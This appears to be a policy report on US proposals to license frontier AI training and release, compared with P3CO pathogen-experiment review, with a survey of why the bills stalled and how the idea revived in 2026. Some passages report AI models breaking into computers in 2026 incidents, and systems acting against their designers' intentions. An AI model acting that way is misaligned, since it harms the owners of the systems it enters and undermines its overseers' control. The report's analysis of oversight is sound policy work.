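Companies in China have kept launching services at an increasing rate under a system that makes them wait for review, so it is hard to argue that review before release is inherently unworkable. China's experience provides much less evidence about whether officials could judge catastrophic risk. Congress also could not copy China's tests, because a US agency would violate the First Amendment if it refused a chatbot a licence because the chatbot criticised the government. A licensing law for weapons risks would have to avoid any judgement of that kind.

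The EU's notification duty would be easier to adopt. It resembles the reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 order but adds an enforceable deadline and further duties, and it doesn't require officials to predict what a model will be able to do. Congress might also borrow the EU's power to designate models below the threshold, which addresses one of the most common objections to thresholds based on training compute.

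The EU's heavy reliance on controlling market access would suit the US less well. Most leading Western developers train their models in America, where the Commission has no practical way to halt a training run. Its main leverage is to keep a product from 450 million potential customers. A US authority could inspect data centres and draw on classified knowledge of weapons that the Commission's outside experts may lack. A law that took effect only when a model reached the market would leave both advantages unused.

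## How closely each proposal resembles experiment-level review

Officials with access to data centres and classified knowledge could judge a training plan before the run began, but few of the American proposals call for this. The table applies five questions drawn from P3CO, the US review of risky pathogen experiments, to the main proposals. "Before training" corresponds to reviewing an experiment before it starts. Where a proposal has two separate checks, each has its own row.

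| Proposal | Before training? | One project? | Outsider decides? | Can refuse? | Weighs benefits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P3CO | Yes, before the experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, read as a developer licence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on undefined grounds | No |
| 2024 Senate framework: notice of training | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2024 Senate framework: release licence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
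| S. 5616 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | No | Only a court | Only in court |
| S. 2938 | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, if companies only file plans | Plan filed | Yes | Only at release | Only at release | No |
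| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, if plans need approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training permits proposed in *Certified Safe*, by the Center for AI Policy and by ControlAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Counting the yeses in each row would be misleading, because some answers mean little without others. The 2024 Senate framework has four yeses across its two checks, but officials who heard about a particular run would have no power to refuse until it was over.

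### Reviews without a decision

SB 1047 is hard to classify because its paperwork resembled P3CO's. A developer would have had to write a protocol before training, specific enough for an outsider to check, and P3CO reviewers likewise considered a plan for reducing an experiment's risks. But under SB 1047, the developer could have sent the authorities a copy of the protocol and started training without waiting for approval.

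California's Attorney General could have sued over an inadequate protocol, so the state could in principle have refused to allow a training run. But the run would have continued until the state found a problem, sued and won, and training might have finished by then.

SB 1047 even had a weak counterpart to the weighing of benefits in experiment-level review. It prohibited the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the usefulness of the conduct and the burden of making it safer. A judge might therefore have weighed a model's benefits against its risks, but probably only after an accident.

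S. 2938 brings in outside testers, but they could not delay a training run, and there is no pass mark for release. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress "empirical data". It calls for blind evaluations and independent assessments where feasible, and for an analysis of trends in abilities such as self-replication and automated AI development.

S. 2938 is better understood as preparation for experiment-level review than as an example of it. A programme that tested every model above 10^26 operations could show how well developers' forecasts had matched the results, and that record would be useful to anyone who later had to review training plans. P3CO reviewers received only four projects, which gave them few past cases to learn from.

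A developer licence also falls short of experiment-level review, because officials need not see what a licensed company plans to do next. In biology, the Federal Select Agent Program uses both kinds of control. Laboratories must register, and they also need federal approval for each of a few restricted experiments, such as deliberately making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework has no equivalent list of training runs that would need separate approval.

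### Decisions about a finished model

S. 5616 would have let an official refuse permission, but only after the developer had built the model, whereas P3CO put the decision before the experiment. Biology has also had reviews that came after the work was done. In late 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two research teams leave details out of papers on avian influenza viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, but it reversed its advice a few months later. The board could consider only what the teams should publish, because both had already made their viruses.

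S. 5616 also addressed training by calling for mandatory standards to reduce the five listed risks during development, including in how companies select and process data. These standards would have worked like general biosafety rules, which a laboratory must follow whether or not anyone has reviewed its next experiment.

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act can cover training, but they would be hard to use before a run starts. The Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and no such model exists when a run begins.

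The burden of proof also differs. A P3CO project had to satisfy all eight criteria, so serious doubt about its safety counted against it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce has to justify an emergency order at a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), so the same doubt would eventually favour the developer. This difference matters a great deal when nobody can measure the risk well, and it probably separates emergency powers from experiment-level review more than timing does.

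### The bill that comes closest

Of the bills introduced in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to experiment-level review if officials have to approve a company's plan before training. Sanders and Casar's early summary said the pause would last until the new regulator had established "model review processes to ensure safe and secure development and deployment", which suggests a review of particular models that starts before release. But the summary came out before the bill, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) mentions federal approval only before deployment. If companies only have to file their plans, the bill is much more like the 2024 Senate framework, with a charter and inspectors added.

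Even if the Sanders–Casar bill requires approval of plans, it treats the most dangerous projects differently from P3CO. P3CO reviewers dealt only with experiments expected to involve an enhanced pathogen, and they allowed two influenza projects to continue with changes. The bill bans any system with a listed "precursor" trait, such as the ability to help design biological weapons, so an official could hardly approve a plan expected to produce such a system. The new department would therefore review only the less dangerous projects.

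It is not entirely clear how strict the ban is. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification, one of the traits, as something for officials to monitor, which would leave them more room for judgement. The provisions described in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) leave them very little room. If Reason's account is right, the bill resembles the US ban of July 2026 on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research more than it resembles P3CO.

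*Certified Safe*, ControlAI's plan and the Center for AI Policy's model bill, all written outside Congress, would require an official to approve a particular training run before it started. *Certified Safe* goes furthest in treating the run as an experiment, because its board compares results with the developer's forecasts and can stop the training. None of the three makes a model's benefits part of the decision.

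### How a training run differs from an experiment

A virologist who applies for a grant can name the strain, the planned changes, the animals and the level of containment, and can usually predict a result, such as the altered virus spreading more easily. An AI developer can describe the computing resources and initial data for a training run, but the run lasts for weeks or months, and engineers adjust it as it proceeds. They may change the mixture of data or return to an earlier checkpoint, and they often choose the methods for refining the model later.

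The difference in predictability between virology experiments and AI training is partly one of degree. Some virologists pass a virus repeatedly from one animal to another to see which mutations appear, so they don't know the result in detail beforehand either. But they know which property they are selecting for, and a reviewer can prepare for it. AI training may produce an ability to help with a biological weapon without anyone aiming for it.

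That makes it harder to decide which training runs need a review. Under P3CO, a funding agency had to refer a project for review if the agency reasonably anticipated that the work would involve an enhanced pathogen. A few years ago, most AI developers could have said they anticipated nothing comparable. After the break-ins of 2026, a company planning a more capable successor to one of the models involved could hardly deny that the new model might also break into computers. A similar rule for AI would now cover most frontier runs.

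AI reviewers would then have far more work than reviewers in biology. P3CO reviewers received four projects over about six years, while Epoch AI's projection implies more than 40 new models a year above 10^26 operations in the late 2020s. AI reviewers would also have to work faster. The two influenza projects went to review in 2018 and regained their funding in 2019, and a planned frontier model could become obsolete in that time.

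Reviewers could deal with changes during a run by approving limits instead of an exact recipe. A permit might set a maximum number of operations, list kinds of data that the company may not add without asking, and require a new decision if the model became much more capable than forecast. The FRONTIER Act's rule on "substantial modification" would not cover changes during a run, because it concerns changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing the weights or adding a feature.

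When an experiment is over, the laboratory can destroy the virus and keep the results, but a company trains a model in order to use it, so much of the danger comes after training. A review that copied P3CO too literally would examine the training run carefully but not monitor the model afterwards.

### Private money and the need for a statute

Because frontier developers rely on private money, an AI version of P3CO would need a statute. The government's existing powers are a poor substitute, as its use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 showed. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that even if the decision was justified, officials had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. The government also used those powers only after Anthropic had released the models.

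Making the review binding by statute would also change how it works. Scientists have no right to a grant, so HHS could turn down a project without telling the public why. But a company forbidden to spend its own money on a training run would probably sue, so officials would need written criteria and enough evidence to persuade a judge. They might find it hard to refuse a run based on a forecast. The statute could help them by requiring the applicant to show that its plan is acceptable, which is the reverse of the FRONTIER Act's rule for emergency orders.

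The select-agent rules, which also bind private laboratories, show that experiment-level review is feasible, at least on a small scale. But they restrict only a short list of experiments, defined by what the scientist does. No legislature could yet write such a list for AI, because nobody knows which steps in training reliably produce a dangerous model.

### Whether the work is worth doing

Almost all the AI proposals would have regulators assess only whether a developer's safeguards are adequate for the risk. The findings in S. 5616 said that AI could "dramatically improve and transform our way of life", but the office reviewing a particular model would have considered only the risks and how far the developer had reduced them. In effect, Congress would have made a single decision for all models that frontier AI was worth having.

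A funding agency already has to judge whether research deserves public money, so it can naturally also ask whether the knowledge justifies the danger. There is a reasonable case for not asking the same question about a commercial model, because investors have already judged its value and officials may be bad at predicting what people will find useful. However, investors would not bear most of the harm from a pandemic, so their willingness to fund a model is weak evidence that its benefits exceed the possible harm to everyone else.

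The FRONTIER Act is a partial exception. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) calls it a "risk-based framework", but the act would require licensed verifiers to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would make this judgment only for the largest developers and could not stop a training run or a release themselves.

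The FRONTIER Act's test also omits P3CO's criterion about safer alternatives. Suppose a company could train a model in two ways, each with expected benefits of $20 billion. The cheaper plan has expected losses of $10 billion from a catastrophe. The other removes dangerous biological data before training, which cuts the expected losses to $1 billion. Both plans pass the Act's test because their benefits outweigh the risk. P3CO reviewers would have had to recommend against the cheaper one.

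P3CO's question about alternatives may be the most useful part for AI regulators to borrow. Reviewers would be comparing two plans with the same purpose, so they would not have to value the benefits or reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They would still face arguments about whether the purpose was the same. For example, a company might argue, perhaps correctly, that removing the biological data would make its model worse at medicine.

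### What a true equivalent would require

Under a full equivalent of P3CO, the company with three models would submit three applications, including one for the research model it never plans to sell. Each application would set out:

- what the model is for, and why an existing model or a safer plan would not do;
- the planned computing, data and refinement, with forecasts of dangerous abilities at several checkpoints;
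- the protection of the weights and test environments, and who has the authority to stop the run;
- how the company intends to use the model afterwards, including internally.

Reviewers with no stake in the company would apply fixed criteria and could approve the plan, refuse it or ask for changes. The company could not begin until they had decided. Any conditions would become part of the permit, and the company would have to return to the reviewers before departing from those conditions.

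For the research model, the most important part of the application would be the eight months of internal use. If the company wanted the model to write code for its successors, reviewers might require a human expert to check changes to the training process and ask for a progress report after two months. They might also ask whether the company's current model could do the work, a question that would not come up in an application for a release licence. If the current model could do it, the new run would fail the test of safer alternatives, and the company would save $300 million.

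The commercial model would suit approval in stages. If reviewers allowed training up to 10^25 operations and then wanted to see test results, the cluster in the earlier examples, working at a third of full speed, would reach that point about three and a half days into a five-week run. If computing accounts for the whole $300 million, each week of waiting could leave about $60 million of computing idle, unless the company had other work for the chips. The reviewers would therefore need staff and tests ready before the run began. P3CO reviewers never needed this, because a virus can be stored in a freezer during the review.

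The open model would need two decisions. Before training, reviewers could judge whether the run itself was safe enough, but they would know too little about the model to approve publishing its weights, which would be irreversible. They could allow the run on condition that the company submit the finished model for a second review. The company would then have to decide whether to spend $300 million on a model it might never be allowed to publish.

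## Why most of the proposals stalled

No American legislature has adopted a counterpart to P3CO for AI, or even a simple release licence. Few proposals got far enough to be rejected. The table groups the main proposals by their outcome as of early December 2026 and gives a reason where the dates or a decision-maker's statement supply one.

| Outcome | Proposal | Documented reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
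| Never introduced as a bill | Blumenthal–Hawley framework; the Center for AI Policy's model bill; ControlAI's plan and the academic designs | None |
| Lapsed with a Congress | S. 5616, which grew out of the 2024 Senate framework | Its sponsors introduced it 15 days before the session's last meeting |
| Vetoed | SB 1047 | Newsom objected to thresholds based on size and cost |
| Signed, then weakened | RAISE Act, with its ban on dangerous deployments | Governor Hochul's condition for signing |
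| Referred to committee in September 2025, not enacted | S. 2938 | None |
| Introduced since July 2026 and pending | FRONTIER Act; Homeland Security shutdown bill; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Too early to say |

The pending bills, including S. 2938, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. People's explanations for why most of the proposals in the table stalled are guesses, and each fits some cases better than others.

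### The calendar

S. 5616 had no realistic chance of passing in 15 days. Romney had led the effort, so his retirement may have weakened it, but the other four sponsors stayed in the Senate and could have continued with the bill.

Much milder AI bills, with no licensing requirement, failed at the same time. Senator Cantwell told a hearing in May 2025 that the Senate Commerce Committee had passed seven bills the year before, on subjects such as technical standards and scholarships, but that they "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. She blamed Cruz, saying he had not been ready to negotiate, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

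Altman expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony. In September 2026 he blamed its failure to do so on the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress "to do big things" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). Both explanations are plausible, but they leave out that companies like his changed what they were asking for.

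### What OpenAI asked for

Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Two years later, at the hearing where Cantwell spoke, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems with the government before release would be "disastrous". He was lukewarm even about federal technical standards ("I don't think we need it. It can be helpful"). Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that a different party was now in power. Axios (2025) had already reported in March that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China.

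The timing suggests that the companies adjusted to the Trump administration. Commercial interest could also explain OpenAI's change, because ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users by then and a delayed release would have cost far more than in 2023.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework produced no licensing bill in 2023 or 2024, when Biden was president and Democrats controlled the Senate, so the change of administration in 2025 cannot be the reason. The change may help explain why the two senators' 2025 bill required testing but gave officials no power to refuse a release.

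OpenAI moved partway back toward pre-approval in 2026. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with his message, that in June Altman urged lawmakers to reject federal sign-off before a launch and to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing. The company's blueprint went a little further and proposed compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in a critique that under this plan CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline.

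In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, and a senior executive endorsed a plan for compulsory outside safety reviews (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the company's requests. Such a gate would be close to a release licence if an official controlled it. But the original post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), mentions one only as something OpenAI had adopted for its own Astra model before wider internal use. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress for common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. OpenAI now wants much more oversight than it did in 2025, but it hasn't returned to asking for a licence.

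### Lobbying and election money

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

The two main political spending networks disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors, aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them (Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it supports tighter regulation. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million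 to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature.

Bores lost in June, and his experience may plausibly have convinced some other legislators that an AI bill was not worth the trouble. Nobody has shown that this changed the outcome of any particular bill. The spending also cannot explain the earlier failures, because neither network existed when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when S. 5616 lapsed. The networks became more cautious as the public turned against AI, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores thought the spending against and for him had "really served to elevate the issue".

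The best evidence of industry influence is in the text of bills. Wiener rewrote much of SB 1047 along the lines proposed in Anthropic's letter. The evidence that lobbying caused the veto is weaker, because Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, that the matter should be left to Congress.

### Pre-emption

Pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, has split people who otherwise want federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The idea returned in a more limited form in the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years and left alone laws on their use. An explanatory document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and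 Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new standards.

Safety groups objected to the draft's pre-emption of state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling, Roll Call reported. Earlier that week his group had begun advertising in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed pre-emption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, and listed industry, civil society and labour groups among its opponents.

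Each side wants something the other is reluctant to give up. Companies will accept federal rules partly to get rid of fifty sets of state rules. Safety groups might give up state laws in return for a federal power to stop dangerous releases, but a bill with that power loses the support of companies and many Republicans. This conflict probably makes a deal harder, and the House sponsors have certainly lost allies over it. It is much less clear whether it is what has held up the FRONTIER Act, which also overrides state laws, because that bill is only four months old.

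OpenAI prefers "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common safeguards and Congress later adopts them nationally (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). That would make pre-emption less contentious, since the federal law would resemble the state laws it replaced. But a national law copied from those of California and New York would not require government pre-approval.

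### Incumbents and open models

Politics aside, licensing faces serious objections. Stanford HAI and Guha et al. warned that it could concentrate the market, and Axios reports similar criticism of OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for regulation. Besides the cost of applying, a six-month wait for a decision could put a new company with a single model and a year's funding out of business, while a company with several products on sale can wait. Established companies also supply most of the experts who would write the tests, and their existing methods are likely to become the standard.

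Lehane replies that the rules should cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", and that those laboratories now largely set their own rules, which is itself a concentration of power. The second point is stronger, because a start-up that reaches the frontier is worse off under unwritten rules than under published ones. OpenAI's opposition to approval in 2025 and again in June 2026 also counts against the strongest version of the objection. If licences mainly benefited the leading companies, one would expect those companies to keep asking for them.

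Developers who publish their models' weights separately object that a licence usually comes with continuing duties, such as monitoring users or being able to shut the model down, that nobody can perform for copies on other people's computers. An open developer could be as careful as its closed competitors and still fail to meet them. Open-source developers raised this about SB 1047, and Lehane says frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He adds that most open models are well behind the frontier and compete on cost, control and speed of response.

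Supporters of licensing can answer that a high threshold exempts most open models, and that the inability of the few above it to comply reflects a real difference in risk. But a fixed threshold will cover more open models every year. Lehane himself expects them to approach "today's frontier". A legislature could postpone, but apparently not avoid, a choice between raising the threshold as the frontier moves, which would let increasingly capable models out without review, and leaving it where it is, which would eventually restrict much of open development.

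### China

Cruz, Trump and, in 2025, Altman have argued against strict rules partly by citing competition with China. The argument is that if American companies wait for permission and Chinese ones catch up, the dangerous model still gets built, and the US loses both its military advantage and its influence over how other countries use AI. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the 2025 hearing that the race would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopts.

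To support his case, Cruz said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, that the American one is now over 50% larger, and that technology and shale oil and gas explain nearly all of the difference. This is weak evidence about licensing, because shale has nothing to do with software rules and Europe differs from the US in many other ways.

The main reply to the argument from China is that the effect on the American lead depends on which activity has to wait. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead. A 90-day review before release delays sales, but the company can keep using the model internally and start on the next one, so its research need not slow down. If each new training run has to wait three months for a permit, and the wait doesn't overlap with other preparation, the lead is gone after three runs. The argument is therefore much stronger against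 training permits, and against the open-ended pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, than against a release licence. China's own filing rules also make companies wait before a public launch.

Lehane replies instead that technical leadership matters little if people don't trust the technology enough to use it. Representative Ro Khanna prefers negotiation and has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would answer the objection, but none exists.

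### Staff and tests

Ben Lorica, a data scientist who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand frontier models (Lorica 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). Without them, a licence could be worse than no licence, because officials would approve models they did not understand and the public would trust the approval. Officials also have no agreed set of tests to apply.

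The usual way around this is to use private testers, and the FRONTIER Act relies on them. Lorica warns that they could fail as the credit rating agencies did, which charged the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments before the 2008 crisis. He would prefer testers more like Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, with independent standards and long experience of finding out how things fail.

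Congress could solve part of the staffing problem with money, but tests are harder to buy. A sensible reply is that officials can enforce some requirements before they can measure every danger. Lorica, though sceptical, supports rules on isolating training systems, watching for unauthorised activity by AI agents and reporting serious incidents. An inspector can check whether a training cluster has live internet access without knowing what the model might do with it. That would justify a permit with security conditions, but not a promise that the finished model is safe. Of the five objections, this one has received the least convincing answers when the licence depends on such a promise.

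### Prior restraint

Courts could strike down a licensing law on constitutional grounds even after Congress had passed it. American courts call a rule that requires official permission before publication a prior restraint, and usually strike it down. In the 1990s, lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made this argument for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. On the same reasoning, publishing a model's weights is publishing software, and a chatbot's answers are text that people want to read. Vague licensing criteria would let officials delay approval of a model whose answers they disliked.

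*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* replies that an approval system's procedures could protect developers well enough. This argument has some merit. The 1999 panel stressed that its ruling did not cover all software, and it relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, which nobody does with billions of weights. In 1965 the Supreme Court set conditions for licensing films, including that the censor bear the burden of proof and that a judge decide promptly. A licence that had similar protections and considered only weapons and hacking would stand a reasonable chance of being upheld. S. 5616 might have been hard to defend if a court had applied the film rules, because it allowed 90 days for a review and provided no quick route to a judge.

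No court has ruled on a licence for a frontier model, so whether one would violate free speech remains open. There is no sign that free-speech objections have stopped a proposal so far, and Newsom did not mention them in his veto message.

### What revived the idea in 2026

The summer's testing incidents are the best-documented cause of the revival. Legislators cited them when proposing containment rules, a shutdown power and the superintelligence ban. OpenAI endorsed several California bills that it had not previously supported, and Lehane attributed the change to the "recent jump in capabilities". Amodei called for a more moderate pace in September, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though "pacing is not stopping" (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*). Trump rejected the idea of slowing down.

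Most of the public was on the side of caution. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. The pollsters worded the question differently, which may account for much of the range. Other results bear more directly on government:

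- Eight in ten adults think the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).
- In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost's *Poll* (2026)).
- A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails and 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026)).

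Support for "guardrails" does not imply support for a licence, since someone who wants guardrails might be content with audits or might want a ban. The Harris result comes closest to showing support for a licence, but an agency can regulate without approving anything in advance. Americans also have little confidence in either party to manage AI, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported.

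In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the result shows support for guardrails and that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Trahan is a Democrat, and many voters were angry about data centres and electricity bills, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, named energy costs among his priorities.

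Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, describes varied plans for the new Congress. Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and a law making clear that companies can be liable when their systems cause harm. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency that could police AI companies. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced development "on day one". Wilkins reports that the Sanders–Casar bill is gaining support but that moderate Democrats' backing is uncertain.

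Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers (67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes). Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the veto threat is an opportunity because only light regulation is likely to get past it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Athena Smith, 2026) argues that the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

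Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, says the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate". He thinks a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats could attach AI rules to one of the bills Congress must pass each year. An audit requirement would fit into such a bill more easily than a new licensing agency would.

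Committee chairs can compel company executives to testify without a new law, and Casar wants the executives to do so under oath. In October, senior House Democrats asked five AI companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their systems had acted against their designers' intentions. From January, they will be able to back those requests with subpoenas. Lorica expects many of the current proposals to struggle to become law, but he would not be surprised if some became tests of a candidate's position in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary.
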